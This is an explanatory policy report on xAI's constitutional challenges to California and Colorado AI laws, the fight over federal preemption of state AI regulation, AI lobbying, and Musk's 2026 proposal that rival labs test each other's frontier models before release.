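The main danger to these laws is strict scrutiny, and in one respect SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are more exposed to it than AB 2013. The frameworks they require involve judgment about a disputed subject, which makes them more like the reports in *X Corp.* than a count of data points is. A plan for preventing a biological attack is also harder to describe as consumer information. California could therefore win this case by arguing that AB 2013 helps consumers and still need a different argument to defend SB 53.

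But preventing mass deaths is a much stronger reason for a law than helping people choose a chatbot, and that difference would help SB 53 and the RAISE Act even under strict scrutiny. These safety laws also require some reports to go to state agencies instead of the public. If the court adopts xAI's distinction between reporting to agencies and disclosing to the public, incident reports would be easier to defend than published frameworks.

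A win for xAI would threaten fewer disclosure laws than some people fear. When the Supreme Court ruled for California's crisis pregnancy centers in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a decision that xAI cites, it said it was not questioning long-accepted health warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about products. The Ninth Circuit can't overrule the Supreme Court. A Ninth Circuit decision also wouldn't be binding in New York, where the federal appeals court upheld labels for products containing mercury in 2001. Even xAI's opponents doubt it will win. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation put its chances at "probably pretty low".

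Even if xAI loses narrowly, the ruling could cause trouble for states. If the court keeps intermediate scrutiny, a developer challenging a disclosure law can demand evidence that the state couldn't have required less disclosure, and legislators rarely compile such evidence in advance. Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology warned Transformer that repeated requests for injunctions could leave laws "pausing or possibly unpausing unpredictably" while AI capabilities advance.

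## Why did xAI sue Colorado?

xAI sued Colorado because SB 24-205 would have made it partly responsible for discrimination in decisions that its business customers make with Grok, such as whom to hire or insure. In court, the company described the case mainly as a defense of Grok's opinions, which the law hardly touched. Colorado replaced the law five weeks later, before it ever took effect, but most of the reasons for doing so were older than the lawsuit.

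### What SB 24-205 required

The law dealt mainly with "high-risk" AI systems, which made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to, or the terms of, education, work, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A system was a substantial factor if it produced any content about a person that someone then used as a basis for the decision. A general-purpose chatbot could therefore become high-risk because of how its customers used it.

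Developers build these systems, and deployers use them in their business. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) describes most of their duties. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) adds that people could correct errors and appeal.

| | Developer, such as xAI | Deployer, such as an employer using Grok |
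|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | Protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination arising from the system's intended and contracted uses | Protect people from known or foreseeable algorithmic discrimination |
| Internal work | Document the training data, the risks and the steps taken against bias, and give this to deployers | Run a risk management program and assess the system's impact every year |
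| Information for the public | Summarize on a website how it manages the risks | Tell people when the system helps to make a decision about them, and let them correct errors and appeal |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of learning that the system has probably caused discrimination | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination |

Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and each violation carried a penalty of up to $20,000. If a developer had met its disclosure duties and followed the attorney general's rules, the law presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the state showed otherwise.

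The law also exempted any system that a company offered or used solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". That exemption became central to the lawsuit.

SB 24-205 was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. In August 2025 legislators met in a special session to revise it, but agreed only to delay it until June 30, 2026, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

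### Is building a model a form of speech?

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed on April 9, makes six constitutional claims. The main one is based on how developers shape a model. They choose its training data, write examples of good answers, decide which answers to reward and give the finished model standing instructions, called a system prompt. xAI argues that all these choices express a view about what the model should say. It suggests that a developer from Oklahoma City could train a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander as the best basketball player instead of Denver's Nikola Jokić.

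xAI wants Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking", and its published system prompts tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it can support them. According to the complaint, preventing unequal outcomes would mean retraining Grok or restricting its answers to fit Colorado's views on fairness. xAI says this is compelled speech, and that the court should therefore apply strict scrutiny.

xAI relies on two Supreme Court decisions. *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) also came from Colorado, where a web designer did not want to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The Court held that the state could not make her create a message she disagreed with. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court treated choosing and arranging posts in a feed as expression, and wrote that a government may not alter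 private speech to suit its own idea of balance.

Neither decision settles whether building a model is speech. In *303 Creative*, Colorado had agreed that the websites were expressive, so the Court didn't have to decide that. In *Moody*, the companies were applying content rules that people had written, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett noted in a separate opinion that the answer might differ if a company left such choices to an AI model. xAI reasonably responds that Grok's users have a right to receive its answers whether or not Grok itself has any rights. The company cites a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail.

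The system prompts are good evidence that xAI tries to give Grok a point of view. Some of xAI's other evidence is much weaker. A blogger asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a gas station 100 feet away to get gas for a car, and only Grok answered "drive". xAI infers that the other three have "some form of eco-bias", but they more likely missed the point of the question.

### Hiring and politics

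Suppose an employer in Denver receives applications from 200 men and 200 women and asks Grok to choose the best 100. Grok picks 62 men and 38 women, which is 31 percent of the men and 19 percent of the women. The women's selection rate is therefore about 61 percent of the men's. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a figure below 80 percent suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory.

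SB 24-205 clearly covered using Grok to screen job applicants. Employment is on the law's list, and the employer would base its decision on Grok's recommendation. xAI says that human resources staff can use Grok to screen résumés. Its terms for the consumer chatbot forbid high-stakes automated decisions about people, but its terms for business customers don't explicitly ban them. xAI could therefore argue that it never intended anyone to screen applicants with the consumer chatbot, but it could hardly argue that about its business products.

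The imbalance alone would not have put xAI in breach of the law. Unequal results had to be "unlawful" to count as algorithmic discrimination, and an employer can usually defend them by showing that its criteria are relevant to the job. xAI also only had to take reasonable care. It could, for example, have given Grok pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's name and reported the results to its customers. If the tests had shown that Grok preferred men, xAI would have had to address that, but doing so would not have required Grok to adopt a political opinion.

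Suppose a student in Boulder asks Grok whether affirmative action is fair. The duty to prevent discrimination would not apply to the answer, because nobody is deciding whether to give the student a job, a loan or a university place. xAI comes close to conceding this when it writes that the law restricts only systems whose content affects certain decisions. At most, xAI would have had to tell the student that Grok is an AI system.

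Colorado has never had to answer the complaint, because the parties soon agreed to suspend the deadlines. But based on the law's definitions, its sponsors could reply that it regulates decisions, not opinions. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), explaining that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech.

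The distinction is less clear when an opinion influences a decision. xAI mentions that employers can use Grok to analyze candidates' social media profiles. If Grok described a candidate's religious posts as a sign of poor judgment, and the employer rejected her for that reason, the law would cover Grok's comment because it led to the rejection. The same comment in a general conversation about religion would not count as discrimination.

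xAI's best point is that its chatbot and its business products use the same model. If xAI retrained Grok to rank applicants differently, the change could also affect how it answers political questions. The complaint claims that every way of complying would require changes to the training data, the model's architecture or its fine-tuning. But it then lists changing the system prompt as one method that researchers have proposed. xAI could give the hiring product its own instructions or filters and leave the public chatbot alone. Its speech claim is therefore strongest for political answers, which the law left alone, and weakest for decisions about applicants.

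### xAI's other claims

In one of its six claims, xAI challenges the law's disclosure duties as compelled speech, with much the same arguments it uses against California's AB 2013. It adds that Colorado could test the models itself and publish the results. That would be a less intrusive way to inform the public, but if Colorado tested only the general model, it would learn little about how a particular employer has set it up.

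Two of xAI's claims concern trade between the states, which the Constitution puts under the control of Congress. xAI has no office in Colorado, and the law protected residents of the state wherever they were. If a Coloradan on a trip saw a doctor whose clinic used Grok, xAI could be liable in Colorado for a decision made elsewhere. A court could avoid this odd result by reading the law more narrowly, and xAI can't say it has no connection with Colorado, because it has customers and many registered users there. xAI also says the burden on the national AI industry would far exceed any local benefit, and points out that legislators had recorded no evidence of algorithmic discrimination. Courts rarely strike down laws on such grounds. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states raised most of the pigs.

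xAI also calls the law too vague. Its complaint about "reasonable care" is unconvincing, since courts apply that standard every day in negligence cases. It is more persuasive about "substantial factor". A judge might use AI to make a spreadsheet of applicants' names, law schools and grades. Because the judge would use the spreadsheet in hiring, the system that made it could count as high-risk, although it had judged nobody.

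The last claim is that the diversity exemption violates the Equal Protection Clause, which limits when a government may treat people differently because of race or sex. xAI says it would have to either keep Grok as it is and risk penalties, or avoid them by building a model that favors certain groups. This overstates what the exemption offered. It covered only systems whose sole purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers, and Grok has many purposes. Widening a pool also doesn't decide who gets the job. Still, Colorado was allowing some race-conscious uses of AI in a law against discrimination, and courts have become much more suspicious of such preferences since the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023.

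### The Justice Department joins

On April 24, 2026, the federal government joined the case on xAI's side. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported that this was the first time the Justice Department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law. The president had already criticized SB 24-205 in a December 2025 order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. Colorado did not oppose the intervention, and the judge allowed it the same day.

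The department left out xAI's claims about speech and trade and relied entirely on equal protection. This may have been partly procedural, because a federal civil rights law gives the government a right to join equal protection cases of general public importance. The administration also wanted to set its own rules for AI, so it had little to gain from a ruling that model design is protected speech.

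Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, divide its theory into two parts. The government alleges that the diversity exemption authorizes discrimination, which is close to xAI's own claim. It also alleges that the law compels discrimination, by the following steps:

1. An AI system produces different results for different groups, without anyone intending it.
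2. The law threatens the companies involved with penalties if they don't reduce that risk.
3. To be safe, they adjust the system until the results are more equal.
4. In a competition for a fixed number of jobs or places, helping one group means hurting people in another because of their race or sex.

In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) said such laws make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology".

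Step 4 doesn't always follow. Suppose Grok chose fewer women in the Denver example because it marked down anyone with a career gap, and more women than men had taken time off to raise children. The employer could tell Grok to ignore career gaps, which would apply the same rule to everyone. Adding points to every woman's score instead would be intentional discrimination, and federal law has banned that kind of adjustment in employment tests since 1991. The department's argument holds for a company that adds the points, but SB 24-205 didn't require any company to do so.

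The theory also affects federal employment law, which has long covered practices that have an unjustified unequal effect, even if no one intended to discriminate. If a state violates the Constitution by telling companies to avoid such effects, the federal rule is in doubt too. The Supreme Court left that question open in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about New Haven's decision to throw out a firefighters' exam because white candidates did better on it. The theory is in tension with xAI's argument that Colorado's law is unnecessary partly because federal statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes".

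### The agreed pause

xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, asked the court to put the case on hold. They pointed out that legislators might soon replace or amend the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse contains his order, which has three main effects:

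- Weiser may not start an investigation or any other enforcement under SB 24-205, or under a law that replaced or amended it in the same legislative session.
- xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for putting the law into practice, and may amend its complaint if necessary.
- Violations remain protected if they happen up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

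The order bars Weiser from enforcing the law against any company, though Cooper and colleagues describe it as an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. The order also has no fixed end date. If Colorado adopted its rules on December 15, 2026, for example, xAI would have until January 12, 2027, to file its request, and the court could then take months to decide.

The court made no finding about whether SB 24-205 was constitutional, so the pause was not a victory for xAI on the merits. Weiser gave up little by agreeing not to enforce a law he wanted to change.

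### What replaced the law

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14. The law applies to automated tools that process personal data and materially influence consequential decisions, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The state kept requirements for transparency, documentation and consumer rights, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains. But the state dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

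The new law would still cover the Denver employer if Grok's ranking materially influenced its choice, but not the student's political question. The main difference for xAI is that it would no longer have a special duty under Colorado's AI law to look for and reduce bias in Grok. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply to the employer and might also apply to xAI. In 2024 a federal court in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, a software company, over its AI screening tools.

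SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the April order also covers it. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that Weiser's office had scheduled a hearing on the rules for October 26, 2026. The office does not appear to have announced final rules since, so xAI has not missed any deadline. As of November 16, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed no amended complaint and no request for an injunction.

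xAI will probably have to rewrite much of its case if it goes on. Its main speech claim and the Justice Department's claim about compelled discrimination both attack a duty that no longer exists. The objections to disclosure and to regulating companies in other states might survive. If xAI pursues them against the milder law, that would suggest it objects to state regulation of Grok's business uses in general. Dropping the case would fit its stated concern about the duty to prevent discrimination.

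### Did the lawsuit change the law?

Colorado's leaders had doubted SB 24-205 from the start. Polis signed it in May 2024 "with reservations", objecting in particular that it regulated results regardless of intent. A month later, Polis, Weiser and Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's sponsor, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser and several other Colorado Democrats asked legislators to delay it until January 2027. That August, Weiser called the law "really problematic". xAI quotes all of this in its complaint. This helps its case in court, but it also shows that Colorado's leaders knew about the law's problems before xAI sued.

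The strongest evidence is a draft that Polis's working group published on March 17, 2026, more than three weeks before xAI sued. It removed the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination and narrowed what developers had to disclose, the same basic changes that the legislature made in May. Rodriguez said in March that the draft "kept the framework" of his law, according to Rocky Mountain Voice.

The lawsuit may have affected the timing. Legislators had failed to agree on changes in 2025, and in late April 2026, with about two weeks left in the session, nobody had introduced the working group's draft as a bill. They then passed SB 26-189 by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, ComplianceHub.Wiki reported. A lawsuit backed by the federal government gave them one more reason to hurry, but they already had to act before the session ended and the old law took effect on June 30.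 The April order eased the pressure of the June deadline by suspending enforcement, but they still passed the bill.

Earlier doubts within Colorado therefore explain the changes to the law better than the lawsuit does. xAI is more responsible for the pause, which has kept Weiser from enforcing even the milder law that replaced the one xAI challenged.

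## Does xAI want federal law to override state AI laws?

Neither xAI nor Musk appears to have publicly asked Congress to override state AI laws. A federal override could help xAI by removing at least one state law that the company is fighting in court. At least one news report credited xAI with a much-quoted line about a "patchwork" of state rules, but the line came from the governor of Colorado.

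Federal politicians have tried to limit state AI laws several times since May 2025:

| Attempt | Result | What Musk or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill, May to July 2025 | The Senate removed it | Musk attacked the bill, but made no known statement on the moratorium |
| Preemption in the annual defense bill, November 2025 | Congress left it out | No known statement |
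| Executive order, December 2025 | In force, but much of it late | No known statement at the time; xAI later cited White House orders in its Colorado suit |
| White House framework for legislation, March 2026 | Not law | No known statement |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft bill, June 2026 | Not law | No known statement |

### The moratorium and Musk's quarrel with the budget bill

House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's main package of tax and spending measures. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) points out that this went further than overriding state laws that conflict with federal ones. Congress had no comparable rules, so in many areas nothing would have replaced the state laws. The moratorium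 would have made California's AB 2013 and Colorado's SB 24-205 unenforceable until 2035.

The Senate version tied the moratorium to $500 million of extra broadband funding. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warned that some of the money could go to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk therefore had two commercial reasons to like the provision. Senators also discussed a five-year version that would have let states keep general laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*. The compromise failed, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main sponsor, voted to remove it once he had lost.

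A week before the vote, Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) named the moratorium's supporters in the technology industry, including Meta, the investor Marc Andreessen, the defense entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and an executive at Microsoft. The article did not mention Musk or xAI. But it reported that companies had mostly left the lobbying to trade associations, so a company could have supported the moratorium without anyone noticing.

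In June 2025, days after leaving his job as a Trump adviser on cutting federal spending, Musk called the bill a "disgusting abomination" because it would increase the deficit. He later complained that it favored old industries over new ones. Defeating the bill would also have defeated the moratorium, but there is no sign that this was his aim, and he kept attacking the bill after the Senate removed the moratorium.

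### The executive order of December 2025

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the defense bill, and Trump supported the idea on social media. When that failed, he signed an executive order on December 11 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. In it, Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
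- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws and make states that had them ineligible for some broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.

The Justice Department set up its task force on January 9, 2026. By June the Commerce Department still had not published its list, according to Jung (2026), and the FCC could not start its proceeding until it did. That proceeding would have been an obvious place for xAI to argue for or against preemption. The company has no well-known comment on the subject to any other federal agency.

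Lawyers doubted from the start that the order would change much. In *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025), Gibson Dunn advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), Ropes & Gray expected the administration's legal theories to meet significant obstacles in court. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has contested each federal move since the order. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is slightly overstated, because agencies can sometimes override state laws when acting within powers that Congress has given them.

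xAI behaved as though state law still applied, and took steps that month to comply with AB 2013 and SB 53. It is tempting to connect the order with xAI's lawsuit against California, filed 18 days after Trump signed, but AB 2013 was about to take effect, which explains the timing better.

The order helped xAI in April 2026, when the Justice Department joined the company's lawsuit against Colorado. The department evidently found the lawsuit useful, but that doesn't mean xAI or Musk had asked for the order. News reports do not appear to credit Musk with shaping it.

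### Who called state AI laws a "patchwork"?

The Colorado lawsuit contains the strongest direct evidence that xAI wants national rules. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted xAI as saying that state regulation "in a patchwork across the country can have the effect to hamper innovation". Read alone, this sounds like a request for the federal government to take over AI regulation.

Governor Jared Polis wrote these words in May 2024, in the letter that accompanied his signature of SB 24-205. xAI quoted him, with attribution, in the fifth paragraph of its complaint, which appears in an extract published by Law360. The Colorado Sun (2024) and TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* both quoted the letter as saying "tamper innovation", while the complaint has "hamper". Insurance Journal's version matches the complaint, so its quotation probably came from the complaint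 and lost Polis's name along the way.

In 2025 Polis's office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that he supported preempting state law for several years to give Congress time to write a national policy (*Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*). But his doubts about Colorado's law helped xAI's case, so xAI had a good reason to quote him whatever it thought of preemption.

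According to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026), xAI itself wrote that Colorado would put its political preferences ahead of "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance". The complaint also cites White House orders that criticize state-by-state regulation. xAI was willing to use the administration's case for national rules when that helped its lawsuit. But none of its six claims is that federal law preempts SB 24-205. That claim would have been hard to make because Congress had passed no AI law that conflicted with Colorado's.

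xAI was asking a court to find that one statute violated the Constitution. If it had won, Colorado could have passed a different law, and other states could have kept theirs unless they had the same defect. Congress doesn't need to find any defect. With a moratorium, it could block a perfectly constitutional state law, along with laws in the other 49 states that xAI has never complained about.

Some observers see the lawsuits as a single campaign. *Musk's legal fight against US state AI laws grows* (Miller, 2026) described an intensifying effort to stop states from regulating AI, with cases in California, Minnesota and Colorado. When it was published in April, the Minnesota case was X Corp.'s challenge to the deepfake law, and xAI had not yet filed its own suit there. xAI has filed three suits since December 2025, which suggests that it dislikes a good deal of state regulation. But it has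 not sued over the frontier safety laws, and Musk endorsed SB 1047, a state bill, when OpenAI was arguing that the federal government should handle the subject.

xAI's free speech argument also sits awkwardly with preemption. Members of Congress who would override state laws usually offer federal disclosure rules in exchange, and a broad ruling for xAI on AB 2013 would endanger those too.

### Lobbying and access to Trump

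Federal lobbying reports don't settle the question. Ithildin's *xAI*, an anonymous online dossier last updated around mid-2026, found no federal lobbying registration under the company's name. This is weak evidence, because the dossier names the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne as xAI's chief executive, apparently confusing the company with Xaira, a drug developer he runs. Even if the finding is correct, SpaceX's own lobbyists could have worked on xAI's behalf since the merger.

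xAI's rivals have left a clearer trail. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $1 million, both records for those companies, Axios reported. In the second quarter Anthropic spent nearly $2 million more, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The sums don't reveal either company's view of preemption.

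MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reported that SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus listed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the regulatory risks facing xAI. A prospectus is the document that a company gives investors before selling shares to the public. Securities law requires companies to warn investors about anything that could seriously hurt the business, and lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so including the state laws is not a request for preemption.

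Musk needs lobbyists less than most executives do because he can call the president. In September 2026 he, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia reportedly spoke to Trump separately and persuaded him to back away from a proposed federal body for testing frontier models. Duprey (2026) wrote in *Gang of 3* that they thought the body would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Wall Street Journal had reported the calls earlier, according to TRT Haber's *Musk ve Zuckerberg yapay zeka düzenleme planlarını geciktirmek için Trump ile görüştü*.

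State laws do not seem to have come up in those calls. If the reports are accurate, Musk used his influence against a new federal check on AI. That would be odd if he mainly wanted the federal government to replace the states as regulator. It would fit better with wanting few binding rules from either, though he may have objected only to that particular body.

### What Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic want

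Meta has the clearest position. Bloomberg Government called the ten-year ban a top priority for the company in June 2025. Two months later, after the ban had failed, Meta, OpenAI and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Everything-PR's *Who Is Lobbying on AI Regulation and What They Actually Want* lists all three as supporters of preemption, along with Amazon, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz, but does not include xAI in that group.

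OpenAI's position is harder to determine. It has since endorsed Illinois's safety law and asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its chief strategist, Chris Lehane, calls this state-by-state approach "reverse federalism". But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited amounts on elections, which is trying to get Congress to override state AI laws. *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) compares the two efforts. Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't prove what OpenAI's policy is, just as Musk's posts don't prove what xAI's is.

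Anthropic prefers federal rules but doesn't want states to stop regulating AI while Congress considers them. *Congress might block state AI laws for a decade* notes that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the critics of the 2025 moratorium, and the company endorsed SB 53 a few months later. xAI has said less than any of the three, and the Future of Life Institute recorded no public xAI stance on preemption.

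### The bills of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework for AI legislation that called for federal law to override state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026). A month later, Axios described that goal as still "distant", partly because Republicans could not easily write a bill that included everything the White House wanted and that Democrats would also support.

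Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried a narrower approach in June. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a companion document from Trahan's office that named some of the laws affected. Roll Call's account of that document does not mention Colorado or Minnesota, so the entries for those states in the table below are based on the draft's distinction between development and use.

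| State law | xAI's position | Probable effect of the June draft |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2013 | Suing to block it | No longer enforceable for three years |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | None stated | "Federalized": similar duties in federal law, which state attorneys general could enforce |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Lawsuit against its predecessor on hold | Mostly unaffected, because it concerns decisions that people make with AI |
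| Minnesota's ban on fake nudes | Suing to block it | Probably unaffected, because it concerns what users can do with a product |

The draft would therefore have given xAI what it wants in California but probably not in Colorado or Minnesota. In return, xAI would have had to publish a federal safety framework, and it would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating the safety requirements, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. A company that wanted only lighter regulation might well have preferred to leave the state laws in place and keep suing.

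Safety groups objected to the preemption clause. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling", meaning states couldn't add rules stricter than the federal ones. His group also ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state.

By December the main proposals had moved toward setting a federal minimum standard. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws. The three are Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Schiff's bill would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

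None of the three bills is law. A Utah legislator, a technology industry representative and a privacy advocate were still publicly debating federal preemption on December 2, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). xAI does not appear to have responded to any of the bills. Under all three, xAI could face a federal regulator and still have to obey any stricter state laws, so if it wants preemption, it now has a strong reason to ask for it openly.

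## What oversight does Musk propose now?

In July 2026, Musk proposed that leading AI companies test each other's most advanced models shortly before release, with the government stepping in only if a developer ignores a serious danger. This would place a much lighter burden on developers than SB 1047. In September he endorsed a rival's call to slow AI development, and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House.

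### How rival labs would check each other

Musk set out the plan on July 20, in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*. It has four steps:

1. The leading companies hold an informal call every week or every few weeks to discuss safety and security problems.
2. Before releasing a model far more intelligent than any existing one, a developer lets its competitors test it for a week or two.
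3. The competitors report any dangers they find, and the developer deals with them.
4. If a model is very dangerous and its developer does nothing about it, the competitors alert the government, which can limit the release.

Competitors would test the model through an API, which lets outside software send it questions and receive answers, without the developer handing over the model itself. Musk would include the leading Chinese companies, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* adds that the labs would flag risks to both Washington and Beijing. He wanted the arrangement to start immediately and called six months a long time to wait.

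Musk doubts that government officials could review models. He said that someone who lacks a deep technical understanding and isn't building frontier models would find it hard to know whether a model should be released. He argued that competitors have the knowledge and a reason to point out each other's mistakes. His example was Anthropic's Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws. The US government had threatened to restrict it with export controls, but Musk said it was Amazon that had noticed the danger and called the White House.

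That example supports his case less than it seems to, because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and so had a financial reason not to raise a false alarm. OpenAI would not have that reason. Government scientists also know some things that AI companies don't. For instance, checking whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is accurate may require classified information.

### Is this a retreat from SB 1047?

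| | SB 1047 | Musk's July proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The developer, with an outside auditor checking its compliance every year | Competing developers, before release |
| Does it bind? | Yes, as state law | No |
| What triggers intervention | An unreasonable risk of critical harm, or a breach of the developer's other duties | A serious danger that the developer is not addressing |
| Who is accountable | The developer, to the attorney general and the courts | The developer might face limits on its release, but Musk mentioned no penalties |

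Musk's July proposal is clearly weaker on legal duties than SB 1047, the bill he backed in 2024. A violation of SB 1047 could have cost xAI millions of dollars, but under Musk's plan a company could refuse to take part and pay nothing. The plan is stricter in one respect, because it asks developers to let outsiders test a model before release, which SB 1047 did not require.

Musk said the government should have the power to restrict a dangerous model, but he didn't ask for a law. He could have asked for one in addition to the plan, which he described as the easy, quick thing to do and said could grow into something more. He could reply that a law takes months or years to pass, while the companies could hold their first call next week.

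His general outlook had also changed. He told The Economist that he had decided to "look on the bright side" and that even if there were a button to stop AI, people probably shouldn't press it.

### A flaw found a week before release

Suppose Google plans to release a model on the 15th of the month and gives its competitors access on the 1st. On the 8th, a tester at xAI finds a simple trick that makes the model write working attacks on hospital software.

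If Google takes the warning seriously, the plan works well. xAI sends Google the exact prompts, Google confirms the problem and adds a safeguard, and xAI tries the prompts again. The release might be delayed by a few days, and no official has to act.

But if Google replied that older models can already write similar attacks and kept to its release date, xAI would have to alert the federal government. Musk didn't say which agency it should contact or what evidence it would need. He spoke of "some of the leading companies" raising the alarm, so it isn't clear whether a warning from xAI alone would be enough. His plan spares officials the routine reviews but leaves them the hardest cases. In this one, they would have less than a week to settle a technical dispute between two competitors, which is the kind of judgment Musk thinks they can't make.

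Google could also block the exact prompts that xAI used and leave the underlying weakness in place. Google would then be taking steps to address the danger, so it is unclear whether the government should still intervene.

Under SB 1047, xAI would not have seen the model before release, so Google might have missed the flaw. But if Google had known of an unreasonable risk and released the model anyway, California could have sued the company. Musk's plan is better at finding a flaw in time but worse than SB 1047 at making the developer act on it.

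### Would competitors make good reviewers?

A company that is behind has a commercial reason to exaggerate problems, because it gains from every week that the leader's model is late. Musk's answer is that competitors would not be shy about reporting problems, which is true but doesn't address exaggeration. A better answer is that the developer and the other reviewers can repeat a test, which would expose an invented flaw, though they could still disagree about how dangerous a real one is.

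xAI could also be biased in favor of some of the companies whose models it would review, because its parent company, SpaceX, sells them computing power. IBTimes UK's *Another AI Firm Is Paying SpaceX $6.3B for Nvidia Compute* (2026) put the commitments from Google and Anthropic at $26 billion. If xAI reported a danger in a Claude model, it could delay a product from one of SpaceX's biggest customers.

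Musk compared his plan to film ratings, which the Motion Picture Association, Hollywood's trade group, has run for decades. The association employs parents from outside the industry to rate films, rather than having studios rate their competitors' films. The comparison therefore supports independent reviewers paid for by the industry.

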